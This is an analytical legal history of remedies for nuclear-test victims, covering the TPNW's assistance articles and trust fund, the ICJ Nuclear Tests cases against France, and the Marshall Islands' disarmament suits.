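The treaties of 1963 and 1985 contain nothing for people whom earlier tests had already harmed. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, does. It bans the weapons outright, and Articles 6 and 7 deal with the damage:

- Under Article 6, each party must help people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear weapons have harmed, including with medical care and psychological support. It must also take steps to clean up contaminated areas that it controls.
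- Under Article 7, parties in a position to help must assist affected parties. A party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has its own responsibility to do so.

No state that tested in the Pacific has taken on that last responsibility. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban.

Kiribati is a party and has done much of the work on these articles with Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. They have chaired the parties' working group on assistance and clean-up since 2022. In 2023 they took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on it by a huge majority. Britain and France voted against it, and the United States abstained. On 1 September 2026 Kiribati and Kazakhstan chaired a UN meeting on assistance. IPS's *Nuclear Victims’ Experiences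 Must Be at the Heart of Global Efforts* (2026) includes a photograph of Oemwa Johnston, a fourth-generation survivor from Kiribati, at the meeting.

The parties' main project is an international trust fund. In March 2025 they planned to launch it at the treaty's first review conference, according to The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Weapons Ban Conference Chaired by Kazakhstan Concludes with Key Agreements*. The conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, did not launch it. The parties set up a committee to work out how to run and finance the fund, and a scheme to match affected countries with donors. These details come from 洞口 (2026), in *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに*, a report for the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. The parties' next meeting is in November 2028.

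The conference also adopted a declaration by consensus. Among other things, it asked nuclear-armed states to keep decisions about using their weapons under human control as they add AI to their command systems.

*Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the TPNW* (Atwood and Delaflora Cassol, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, helps explain the delay. It sets out three options: a fund under the UN's disarmament office, a fund under the parties' own control, or a gradual approach that begins by finding out what victims need and who might pay. The conference chose something close to the gradual approach. Atwood and Delaflora Cassol also warn that money is increasingly scarce. Among the funds they examined as models, the one for the Arms Trade Treaty limits grants to $100,000 for a year, and the one for victims of human trafficking limits them to $20,000 for a year or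 $60,000 for two. The $2 million that Japan received in 1955 would be worth more than $20 million today, so it would take over 200 grants at the Arms Trade Treaty limit to match it.

### Duties without the testing states

Article 6 obliges Kiribati, one of the poorest countries in the Pacific, to care for people exposed to British and American nuclear tests. The treaty's parties agreed at their first meeting, in 2022, that affected states should begin by assessing the harm and drawing up national plans, according to Article 36's *Vienna treaty meeting challenges nuclear possession, commits to practical action*. Marshallese officials have objected that the treaty puts the burden on the victims' own government. Partly because of this concern, the Marshall Islands held back from signing after voting for the text in 2017.

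There are still good reasons for the arrangement. A sick person in Kiritimati needs a clinic nearby, and only Kiribati can run one there. Article 6 also does not affect other states' obligations, so Kiribati gives up no claim against Britain or the United States by accepting it. It can accept help and continue to argue that the nuclear-weapon states concerned have a "special responsibility", a phrase from a 2025 statement on the fund published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

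The treaty banning landmines offers some encouragement. It too makes affected countries responsible for clearing their land and helping survivors, and the United States has spent billions of dollars on such work abroad without joining the treaty. But a government can pay to clear someone else's mines without implying that it did anything wrong. If Britain, France and the United States paid into a fund for victims of their own tests, they would come much closer to admitting wrongdoing. Their votes in 2023 suggest that they see it that way, which leaves the fund dependent on countries that never tested nuclear weapons, such as New Zealand and Austria.

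Even a well-financed fund might not reach most of the exposed people in the Pacific. *声を上げる世界の核被害者* (川崎, 2026) reports that a survivor of the French tests in Polynesia and a group that supports Japanese fishermen exposed to the Bikini tests spoke at the review conference on 2 December 2026. France and Japan are outside the treaty, so neither owes these people anything under Article 6.

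## The Nuclear Tests cases against France

New Zealand and Australia were already suing France at the International Court of Justice when the frigate *Otago* sailed for Moruroa in June 1973. Both had filed on 9 May, a week after a French minister told parliament that the tests would go ahead despite foreign protests.

Australia and New Zealand had not always objected to nuclear tests in the Pacific. McWhinney recalls in *International Law-Making and the Judicial Process* (1975) that both had willingly helped the United States and Britain with theirs. He attributes the change mainly to Labour governments taking office in both countries in 1972.

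### Whether France had consented

The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. France had not agreed to this case, so Australia and New Zealand relied on two promises France had made earlier.

One claimed basis for jurisdiction was the General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, a 1928 treaty. Its members agreed to take disputes about their legal rights to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which the League of Nations had set up. The statute of the present International Court of Justice lets it take over such cases if the older treaty is still in force. According to the Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), France and Australia both joined the General Act on 21 May 1931.

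The other basis was France's acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, the Court's power to hear cases between states that have agreed in advance to such cases. France had filed a new declaration on 20 May 1966, which excluded "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". Six weeks later it exploded its first bomb at Moruroa. The exclusion made this a weak basis for the suits. France had attached no such exclusion to the General Act, so the outcome was likely to depend on whether that treaty was still in force.

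France replied by letter on 16 May 1973, arguing that the General Act had been part of the League of Nations system and had lapsed with it. It added that even if the treaty had survived, it could not override the newer declaration. France therefore refused to appoint a representative and asked the Court to drop the cases. In June it published a White Paper arguing that the whole matter was political and military, and therefore not for judges to decide.

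New Zealand replied that France had acknowledged the General Act more than once since 1946. In January 1974 France withdrew from the Act and ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. If the Act had already lapsed, France had no need to withdraw, although a careful government might do so anyway to prevent further suits. The Court never decided whether the Act was still in force.

The White Paper also defended the tests on factual grounds. In McWhinney's summary, it argued that balloons kept the fireballs off the ground, that the prevailing winds blew away from Australia and New Zealand, and that French tests had produced 1.8 per cent as much radiation as those of the other nuclear powers. The distances he quotes from it range from 990 kilometres for Pitcairn Island to 6,700 for Sydney, and do not include Tureia, the nearest inhabited atoll.

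### Rights that did not depend on illness

France had a fairly good case that its tests did not endanger the health of Australians and New Zealanders. A study published in New Zealand in 1972 had found no significant hazard there, and later dose estimates support that finding. Australia and New Zealand therefore needed claims that could succeed without proof that anyone had fallen ill.

Four of the Court's judges, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974), in *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, set out the three rights that Australia claimed:

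- Every state had a right to be free of atmospheric nuclear tests. Australia argued that customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as law, now banned them. It cited the 1963 test ban treaty, which 106 states had joined, as well as UN resolutions and diplomatic protests.
- Fallout that entered Australia without its consent violated its sovereignty. Besides any physical harm, France had taken away Australia's power to decide what happened on its own territory.
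- The tests interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas and polluted the water, much as Margolis had argued about the American tests.

New Zealand listed five rights, according to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1973). They were similar to the rights Australia claimed, but New Zealand also made claims on behalf of the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau. It asserted that all states have a right to an environment free of unjustified radioactive contamination, and it counted the "apprehension, anxiety and concern" of its people as a form of harm.

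The claim about sovereignty had the firmest basis in older law, but it was very broad. Smoke from ordinary factories also crosses borders, and few governments would accept that every particle of it is illegal. When a judge asked about this, Australia distinguished between matter that comes from a normal use of a state's territory and matter that does not. That distinction is sensible, and nuclear explosions are clearly not a normal use.

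The claimed right to be free of all atmospheric tests raised the separate question of whether Australia could sue over a rule that protected everyone. In 1970 the Court had said that states owe some obligations, such as the duty not to commit genocide, to the whole international community, and that every state has a legal interest in them. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all". Australia argued that the ban on atmospheric tests was one of them, so a state could enforce it without having suffered damage itself.

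The Court never ruled on whether Australia could sue without showing an injury of its own. It has since let Belgium sue Senegal over torture, and The Gambia sue Myanmar over genocide, without requiring either to show such an injury. In both cases the defendant had joined a treaty on the subject. France had refused to join the test ban treaty, so Australia had to show both that customary international law banned the tests and that any state could enforce the ban.

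### The order of June 1973

The applicants expected France to test again within weeks, long before the Court could reach a judgment. They asked for provisional measures, which are orders to protect the parties' rights in the meantime.

The Court could make such an order without being sure that it had jurisdiction, as long as the General Act or the French declaration appeared to provide it. It also required little proof of the risk of harm. The judges considered it enough that the evidence did "not exclude the possibility" that fallout might cause irreparable damage.

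On 22 June 1973 the Court voted 8 to 6 for the measures in each case. It told all the parties to do nothing that might aggravate the dispute, and told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the applicants' territory. For the time being, it declined to protect the other rights. France could therefore have complied by testing only when the wind would keep the fallout away from Australia, New Zealand and the three island territories.

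France exploded its next bomb 29 days after the order, while the crew of the *Otago* watched. It carried out 12 atmospheric tests between the order and the end of the 1974 series. Australia told the Court that fallout from them had reached its territory, and called this "a clear and deliberate breach" of the order. The judges recorded the complaint in their final judgment but did not say whether they agreed. At the time, lawyers disputed whether provisional measures were binding, and the Court did not rule that they were until 2001, in a case between Germany and the United States.

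### How the judgments ended the dispute

The Court had told the parties to argue first about jurisdiction and admissibility. Australia and New Zealand did so at hearings in July 1974, which France did not attend. Meanwhile, French officials were making statements outside the Court about France's future tests.

| Date in 1974 | Speaker | What France announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | President's office | France will be "in a position" to test underground after the summer's series |
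| 10 June | Embassy in Wellington | The coming atmospheric tests will be the last "in the normal course of events" |
| 25 July | President Giscard d'Estaing | He has made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests will be the last |
| 16 August | Defence minister | The government has done its best to make these the last atmospheric tests |
| 25 September | Foreign minister, at the UN | France has taken steps to test underground from 1975 |
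| 11 October | Defence minister | There will be no atmospheric tests in 1975 |

On 26 September Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Australian Senate that France's statements were not a legal commitment. He argued that France had said it was preparing to test underground but had not promised never to test in the air again.

The Court disagreed with him on 20 December 1974, by 9 votes to 6 in each case. It reached its decision in three steps.

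The Court began by asking what the applicants really wanted. Australia had asked it to declare that further atmospheric tests were "not consistent with applicable rules of international law" and to order France to stop. The majority looked beyond this wording to Australia's letters and speeches, in which Australia had repeatedly demanded an assurance that the tests would end. It concluded that Australia's aim was to stop the tests and that a ruling on the law was only a means to that end.

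The judges then considered whether France had given such an assurance. They held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound. The statement need not be in writing, and no other state has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. The judges based this rule on good faith, because other governments must be able to rely on what a state solemnly tells them. In the Court's view, Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers had told the world that the atmospheric tests would end, and France could not change its mind at will.

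The Court reasoned that Australia wanted the tests to stop and France now had a legal duty to stop them, so the dispute had disappeared and the claim "no longer has any object". It applied the same reasoning to New Zealand's claim. It did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful or whether it had jurisdiction.

The second step, the best known, is open to doubt. The judges said that courts should interpret narrowly any statement that limits a state's freedom. Yet they found a permanent duty in remarks that mostly described France's plans, made by a government that denied having broken any law. In 1986 a panel of the Court was much more cautious in a border dispute between Mali and Burkina Faso. It refused to treat an interview with Mali's president as a binding promise, partly because the two countries could easily have signed an agreement.

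In practice, though, the finding stood. France could hardly reject it without announcing that it might resume atmospheric tests. At The Hague in 1995, its lawyers referred to the commitment that France had "entered into" in 1974 and based their defence on it.

### What the dissenting judges would have decided

Onyeama and colleagues objected mainly to the first step. Australia had called the declaration of illegality the "main prayer" of its application and had said it would not need an order if France promised to obey the declaration. They argued that the declaration was therefore Australia's main request, and the order was a means of making France comply with it.

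The dissenting judges also argued that a ruling would have had a practical use. They read Australia's request about "further" tests as covering every test after it filed its case on 9 May 1973. France's promise about 1975 and later could not settle whether the 12 tests of 1973 and 1974 had been lawful. Australia had said that it did not intend to seek damages "at the present time", which left it free to do so later. Even without damages, a finding that France had broken the law would have been a recognised form of redress.

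The procedure troubled them as well. As the Court had instructed, the parties argued about jurisdiction and admissibility, without any warning that the case might depend on what the French statements meant. Several of those statements came after the hearings. The Court also told France that it had a new legal obligation without first establishing its own jurisdiction.

The dissent is much more convincing than the majority about what the applicants had asked for, and its argument is stronger still for New Zealand. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, a summary of both judgments, shows that New Zealand had not requested an order. It asked only for a declaration that the tests violated its rights and that any further tests would too. The majority treated this request for a ruling on the law as a request for something else.

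Scholars also criticized the decision. *The International Court of Justice and the Nuclear Tests cases* (Elias, 1983) cites commentators, one of whom called it "a judicial avoidance of confrontation with political authority". Elias was himself a judge of the Court, but he joined after the judgments.

That description is probably fair, but avoidance had advantages for the applicants, who might have lost. China and France had both rejected the test ban treaty, which made it harder to argue that customary law bound every state, and a ruling that atmospheric tests were lawful would have been a disaster for the countries downwind. If the applicants had won, France might have ignored the judgment as it had ignored the order. The dissenting judges thought the claims reasonable enough to deserve a full hearing, but took care not to say which side was right.

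### Fiji's application

Fiji, independent since 1970, had also received French fallout, and in May 1973 it applied to join the cases. The Court's statute allows this if the decision may affect a state's legal interests. In July the Court deferred the applications until it had decided on jurisdiction and admissibility. It never decided on either, and in December 1974 it ruled that the applications had lapsed because there was no longer a case to join.

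Some judges who voted for this result gave other reasons. Jiménez de Aréchaga, in a statement printed with one by Dillard and Waldock (1974), said that Fiji should have failed because it had no agreement with France that would let either country take the other to court. In their parallel *Joint declaration* for the Australian case, Dillard and Waldock said that the Court should have heard Fiji before deciding. The difficulty Jiménez de Aréchaga raised applies to many newer states. Australia and New Zealand could rely on a treaty from the 1920s because they had been members of the League of Nations, but Fiji was a colony at the time.

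### New Zealand's return in 1995

Under the 1974 judgments, an applicant could return to the Court and ask it to examine the situation if "the basis of this Judgment were to be affected". France's withdrawal from the General Act would not by itself prevent such a request, and there was no time limit for making one.

Paragraph 63 became important in June 1995, when President Chirac announced France's last series of tests, which would all be underground. New Zealand could not start a new case because France no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so on 21 August it invoked paragraph 63 instead. The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995) records that New Zealand mainly asked the Court to declare that the tests would violate its rights, or at least that France could not lawfully hold them before carrying out a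 proper environmental impact assessment.

New Zealand had to show that its 1973 case covered underground tests, so it argued that its complaint had been about radioactive contamination from any kind of test. In 1974 everyone had assumed that underground explosions were safe, so a promise to end atmospheric tests had seemed to solve the problem. Scientists now feared that repeated explosions had weakened Moruroa so badly that it might "split open" and release radioactive waste into the ocean. New Zealand argued that if the assumption was wrong, the 1974 judgment had lost its basis.

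New Zealand also argued that the law had changed. France had joined the Noumea Convention of 1986, which protects the South Pacific environment and requires an assessment before major projects that might affect the sea. New Zealand also invoked the precautionary principle, which it said requires a state planning a dangerous activity to show beforehand that the activity will do no harm. This would have reversed the burden of proof from 1973, when the countries downwind had to produce the evidence.

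France replied that the case was over. It argued that its 1974 promise had two inseparable parts, an end to atmospheric tests and a move underground, so continuing to test underground could not undermine a judgment based on both. It also argued that New Zealand had no procedure available, because the statute's ten-year limit for revising the judgment had passed and France had not consented to a new case.

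This time France sent lawyers, although it still denied there was any case for the Court to hear. France exploded the first bomb of the new series on 5 September, six days before the hearings. New Zealand's prime minister wrote to the Court's president asking him to use his emergency powers. The president replied that he could hardly do so without prejudging the question the Court was about to hear.

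On 22 September the judges dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3. They rejected France's procedural argument and accepted that the 1974 clause had created a special procedure for returning to the Court. But they held that the original judgment was based on France's promise not to test in the atmosphere, so only a new atmospheric test could affect it. They refused to consider the evidence about the atoll or the changes in environmental law. They also dismissed applications to intervene from Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia.

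The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995* (1995) outlines the three dissents. Christopher Weeramantry wrote that New Zealand was complaining of the same damage from the same cause, except that the weapons now exploded underground. He argued that the judges of 1974 would not have considered the dispute over if they had known of the danger. He thought New Zealand had produced enough evidence to require an answer from France, and he regretted that the Court had passed up the chance to consider the precautionary principle and the rights of future generations. Abdul Koroma and Geoffrey Palmer, a former New Zealand prime minister whom his country had chosen to sit on the case, also thought the risk of contamination was enough to bring the request within the clause.

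Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who voted with the majority, agreed with New Zealand on several points but thought the wording of its 1973 application counted against it. Under the heading "The Subject of the Dispute", the application described a disagreement about "the legality of atmospheric nuclear tests". This is strong evidence for the majority's reading. New Zealand's formal request in 1973 was wider and covered any test that produced fallout, but in 1995 the Court was interpreting its 1974 judgment, which had plainly treated the case as one about atmospheric tests.

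The result was still hard on New Zealand. In 1974 the Court read its claim narrowly, which allowed the judges to say that France had satisfied it. In 1995 the same reading prevented New Zealand from reopening the case. Its fears about the atoll proved overstated, at least for the near future. The IAEA scientists who examined Moruroa and Fangataufa after the tests found some radioactive material leaking from underground into the lagoons, but judged the amounts too small to harm anyone's health. New Zealand could not have known that in September 1995, which was why it demanded an assessment before any further tests.

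In a Reuters report, Andrew Kelly quoted New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, who correctly said the decision had "no bearing on the merits of French nuclear testing". France's foreign minister called the ruling a victory for "good sense", and the tests continued.

### Whether the suits drove France underground

In June 1974 French officials said they were moving their tests underground because of the stage their weapons programme had reached, and in September the foreign minister said French technology now made the move possible. French officials never gave the lawsuits as a reason.

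Independent evidence supports this explanation. France had already carried out 13 underground tests in the Sahara. In 1972 and 1973 the CEA drilled deep into Eiao, an island in the Marquesas, to see whether it was suitable for underground explosions. The drilling began before Australia and New Zealand filed their cases. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had also moved their tests underground in 1963, without anyone suing them.

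However, technical progress does not fully explain the date. In May 1973 the French government had told parliament that it would not cancel or modify its programme. That November, Australia told the Court that it had seen no sign of France changing its plans for tests in 1974 and 1975. The announcement came in June 1974, under a new president and less than four weeks before the hearings in The Hague. Although France refused to recognise the proceedings, its diplomats delivered the news to both applicant governments within three days, to make sure that they had something to show the judges.

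The suits coincided with union boycotts, naval protests and Peru's break in diplomatic relations, so it is impossible to measure their separate effect on when France moved its tests underground. France would probably have done so within a few years anyway, but international pressure as a whole, including the lawsuits, may well have brought the move forward.

The litigation had a clearer effect on what France said. In June its embassy in Wellington wrote that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", which did not rule out more. Murphy complained publicly on 26 September that Australia still had no real guarantee. Fifteen days later the French defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. A questioner pointed out that he had not added the earlier qualification, and he agreed. The Court relied on that exchange when it found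 that the promise was unconditional. The suits therefore turned a policy of testing underground, which a later government could have reversed, into a legal duty.

### What the applicants obtained

This duty was the two applicants' main gain. France had made its promise to the whole world, so any state, including Fiji and Peru, could hold France to it. France never tested another nuclear weapon in the atmosphere.

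Australia and New Zealand won neither a finding that the tests had been illegal nor any money. The judges noted that Australia had not claimed damages, and France's withdrawal from the General Act had largely ended Australia's chance to do so later. A state opposing some other dangerous activity could cite the cases for their rule about public promises, but the court decided nothing about fallout, sovereignty or consent.

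The people of French Polynesia got even less from the cases. Only states can bring cases, and they were French citizens, so the only government that could have represented them was the defendant. The provisional measures did not mention their islands. France's 1974 promise spared them further atmospheric tests but not underground ones.

France exploded Centaure, the test that contaminated Tahiti, six days after the last of the 1974 hearings.

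## The Marshall Islands' suits against nuclear-armed states

On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then an independent state, filed nine applications at the International Court of Justice, one against each country that it said had nuclear weapons: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Tony deBrum, who had become foreign minister, represented the Marshall Islands.

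The Marshall Islands alleged that all nine nuclear-armed states had failed to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. It did not ask for compensation. Only one of the nine, the United States, had tested nuclear weapons on its islands, and the two countries had settled those claims in the 1980s.

According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the Marshall Islands asked the Court to declare that Britain was breaking its obligations and to order it to comply within a year. The order would have required Britain to pursue negotiations on a disarmament convention, starting them if necessary, but would not have set a date for disarmament. The Marshall Islands also complained that Britain was improving its nuclear weapons and preventing most other states from doing their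 part.

The duty to negotiate comes from Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and every member promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the Court unanimously interpreted this as a duty to hold such negotiations and to conclude them.

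### Why only three cases went ahead

Of the nine, only Britain, India and Pakistan had consented in advance by accepting compulsory jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands deposited its own acceptance on 24 April 2013, exactly a year before it filed. Britain and India both excluded cases from states that had accepted jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier, which probably explains the timing.

The other six nuclear-armed states had given no such consent. The Marshall Islands asked them to accept the Court's jurisdiction for these cases alone, in a covering letter printed with its application against Britain, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2014). None did, so the Court never entered its applications against them on the list of cases. The United States and Russia, which together had more than nine-tenths of the world's nuclear weapons,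 therefore did not have to answer. Nor did France, which had ended its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction during the Nuclear Tests cases.

The British case had the firmest legal basis. Britain belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Marshall Islands could rely on Article VI as well as on customary law. India and Pakistan never joined, so against them it had to show that customary law imposed the same duty. The 1996 opinion gave this argument some support, because the judges concluded that the obligation "exists" without limiting it to the treaty's members, although in their reasoning they applied it formally to those members. Judge Antônio Cançado Trindade argued in 2016 that decades of UN resolutions had helped to make the duty binding on everyone, but the Court did not rule on the question.

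All three respondents objected to the Court's jurisdiction. Pakistan sent written arguments but did not attend the March 2016 hearing. Britain raised five objections. It argued that it had no legal dispute with the Marshall Islands, that exclusions in the two countries' declarations barred the case (two objections), that the other nuclear powers were absent, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. The Court ruled only on whether there was a dispute.

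### What counts as a dispute

On 5 October 2016 the Court held that the Marshall Islands' disputes had never existed, a different finding from 1974, when it held that Australia's and New Zealand's disputes with France had disappeared.

The judges started from the Court's statute, which lets the Court decide only disputes. Under a 1924 definition, a dispute is a disagreement about law or fact, or a conflict of legal views or interests. One state's claim must face "positive" opposition from the other, so that the two hold clearly opposite views about whether a state has met an obligation.

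The Court then said that an applicant need not negotiate first, make a formal diplomatic protest or announce that it intends to sue, unless one of the declarations accepting jurisdiction requires it. The judges look at the substance of the disagreement. They can find evidence of it in letters, speeches at international meetings, a state's conduct, or even its silence when an accusation calls for an answer.

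The decisive requirement was evidence that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware," that the applicant positively opposed its views. This must normally be true on the day the applicant files. Later events can confirm that a dispute existed or clarify what it was about, but the application and the arguments in court cannot create one. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state would have no chance to respond to an accusation before being sued over it.

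### Why the statements were too general

The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two statements. In the first, at a UN meeting in New York in September 2013, its foreign minister urged "all nuclear weapons states to intensify efforts" towards disarmament. The judges read this as encouragement. The minister had not mentioned the duty to negotiate or accused anyone of breaking it, and the call for more effort implied that those states were already making some.

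The other statement was much stronger. On 13 February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshallese delegate said that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations" and that the law required negotiations to begin immediately. The Court gave three reasons for finding this insufficient against Britain:

- Britain was not at the conference.
- The conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, not disarmament negotiations.
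- The delegate criticised all nuclear-armed states and did not say which British actions broke the law.

The generality of the accusation probably mattered most. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Arms and Disarmament (Judgment)* (2016) notes that Pakistan attended the conference where the Marshall Islands made it, and the Marshall Islands still lost that case. The judges thought details were especially necessary because the complaint was about policies that had not changed for years. Without those details, the statement did not call for a reply, so the judges could infer nothing from the respondents' silence.

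The Marshall Islands also pointed to votes at the UN. In December 2013 the General Assembly voted 137 to 28, with 20 abstentions, to call for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations and for talks on a convention. The Marshall Islands voted in favour and Britain against. The Court replied that a single vote on such a resolution does not reveal a state's position on each of its many propositions. That general warning is sensible, but the judges gave little attention to Britain's public explanations of its votes and policy.

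The Marshall Islands' failure to raise the issue with Britain directly, which it accepted, was particularly damaging to its case. Senior British officials had visited the country before it filed, and the two governments had held other meetings.

The judges acknowledged that the islanders' suffering gave their country special reasons to care about disarmament, but the country still had to prove that a dispute existed.

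### The votes

| Respondent | Accepted jurisdiction | Legal basis of the claim | Vote that there was no dispute | Vote that the case could not proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2004 | Treaty and custom | 8–8, decided by the President's casting vote | 9–7 |
| India | 1974 | Custom | 9–7 | 10–6 |
| Pakistan | 1960 | Custom | 9–7 | 10–6 |

The Court's President, Ronny Abraham of France, broke the tie in the British case. The Indian and Pakistani cases were not tied because the Vice-President, Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia, sided with India and Pakistan but not with Britain.

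All six judges from nuclear-armed states voted for Britain, along with the judges from Japan and Italy, while the eight who voted against it came from countries without nuclear weapons. This pattern is awkward in a case about the duties of nuclear powers, especially given the narrow margin, but it does not prove that national loyalty decided the case. The Marshall Islands had chosen one of the eight, Mohammed Bedjaoui, as the statute allowed because it had no national on the bench.

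Peter Tomka, a Slovak judge, accounts for the second vote in each case. He thought that a dispute existed but that the Court could not decide it. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), he argued that judges cannot fairly assess one country's willingness to negotiate without hearing from the countries it would have to negotiate with.

### The dissents of Yusuf and Robinson

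In *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, filed in the British case, Yusuf (2016) called the awareness requirement a new and subjective test. He argued that the Court had always treated the existence of a dispute as an objective matter and that its job was not to look into the "mental processes of States". He also found the majority inconsistent for requiring the respondent to be aware while saying that the applicant need not give notice, and he asked how a respondent could become aware without some kind of notice.

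Yusuf agreed that filing a case cannot create a dispute, but he thought this one had already begun. Britain had voted every year since 1996 against resolutions that called for negotiations to carry out the Court's opinion. In July 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain had opposed a UN working group on disarmament, had not attended its meetings and did not intend to. The Marshall Islands then protested at Nayarit. Yusuf thought these opposing positions were enough to start a dispute and that the arguments in court confirmed it.

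Patrick Robinson of Jamaica went further in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* (2016). He reviewed the Court's decisions since 1924 and found none that made the respondent's awareness a condition. The majority relied on two recent cases, Georgia v. Russia and Nicaragua v. Colombia, but he wrote that the judges in both had mentioned the respondent's knowledge only as a fact, not as a condition. He accused the majority of bringing in a duty to notify "through the back door".

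Robinson also thought that the case against Britain met the majority's own test. Only nine states had nuclear weapons, and everyone knew which ones, so the delegate at Nayarit did not need to name them. The delegate's statement identified the breach as a failure to negotiate and the remedy as immediate talks. Robinson assumed that a copy had reached the Foreign Office by the next day.

Both judges warned that the ruling would encourage pointless refiling. After two years of litigation Britain plainly knew about the complaint, so the Marshall Islands could in principle file again and satisfy the awareness test. In earlier cases the Court had overlooked defects that an applicant could cure by filing again. In 1984, for example, it let Nicaragua proceed against the United States partly because requiring a new application "would make no sense".

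### The case for the majority

Abraham's explanation is the most persuasive on precedent. He had expressed reservations when the Court developed this approach in three judgments between 2011 and March 2016, but he considered himself bound by those judgments. The 2012 judgment supports him well, as the Court refused to hear part of Belgium's case against Senegal over torture because Belgium had not raised its customary-law claims before filing.

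Countries often disagree about policy, and Hisashi Owada of Japan thought a disagreement became a legal dispute only when the respondent was aware of it. He also rejected the idea that the lack of a dispute was a technical defect that an applicant could fix later. Requiring awareness also has a practical benefit, because a government that receives a specific accusation can answer it, change its policy or offer to talk, and some cases will then never reach court.

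The rule is therefore defensible. An applicant can easily write a letter, and the Marshall Islands had no good reason to omit one unless it feared that Britain would withdraw its consent. The way the majority applied the rule is harder to defend. British ministers had publicly argued that renewing the country's nuclear weapons was consistent with Article VI, and the Marshall Islands had publicly said that every nuclear-armed state was breaking it. Britain probably "could not have been unaware" of the disagreement, even if no one had mentioned Britain by name.

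### How later cases have treated awareness

The Court has kept the requirement but made it easier to meet. On 11 October 2019 The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note accusing it of breaching the Genocide Convention through its treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar did not reply, and The Gambia filed its case a month later. Myanmar argued that no dispute could exist until both sides had stated opposing positions. The Court rejected this argument in July 2022 because it would let a respondent block any case by staying silent. It treated Myanmar's month of silence as a denial, given how serious the accusations were and how much Myanmar already knew about them from UN investigations.

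South Africa allowed even less time. It sent Israel a note about Israeli conduct in Gaza on 21 December 2023 and filed under the same convention eight days later. In January 2024 the Court found enough evidence of a dispute to order provisional measures. As well as the note, it relied on South Africa's earlier public statements and Israel's public rejection of the accusation of genocide. At that stage the judges needed only to find that a dispute appeared to exist, so the order is weaker authority than the ruling on Myanmar.

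These cases suggest that one specific letter can accomplish what the Marshall Islands' speeches did not. They do not show that a month will always be enough, because both concerned alleged mass killing that people around the world were already arguing about. A state with a less familiar complaint would be wise to wait longer.

### Britain closes the door

The Marshall Islands did not file again. On 22 February 2017, less than five months after the judgment, Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. The new terms (UK Government, 2017) exclude any claim connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons, unless the four other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and take part in the case. China, France, Russia and the United States do not accept compulsory jurisdiction, so that condition is unlikely ever to be met.

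Duncan (2017), the minister who announced the change to parliament, referred to the Marshall Islands' case in his statement, *International Court of Justice*. He argued that Britain's conduct on disarmament could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation", as quoted in the Australian magazine Inside Story. This is close to Tomka's argument and has some force, since Britain cannot conclude a disarmament treaty alone. But a court could still ask whether Britain had refused to attend talks it was invited to.

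The exclusion also covers much more than disarmament negotiations. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a research organisation, points out in *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* that the exclusion would bar a case even if Britain used nuclear weapons against a country that had none. The wording also seems broad enough to cover past tests. Kiribati could not have used this route anyway, because Britain's declaration excludes disputes with Commonwealth members.

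Canada has since narrowed its own acceptance. Since August 2023 it has required states to give at least six months' written notice before suing it, as Britain's declaration also does. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny 2026) describes Canada's exclusions, taken together, as a withdrawal in practice.

### The suit in American courts

The United States did not accept the International Court's jurisdiction, but the Marshall Islands could still sue it in American courts. On the same day in April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed a case in a federal court in California, again relying on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It asked the judge to declare that the American government had breached the treaty and to order it to begin negotiations.

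The court dismissed the case in February 2015 without deciding whether the United States had negotiated in good faith. It held that the Marshall Islands lacked standing (the right to bring the claim) because an order against one country could not make the others negotiate and so would not remedy the harm. It also held that the case raised a "political question", which the US Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

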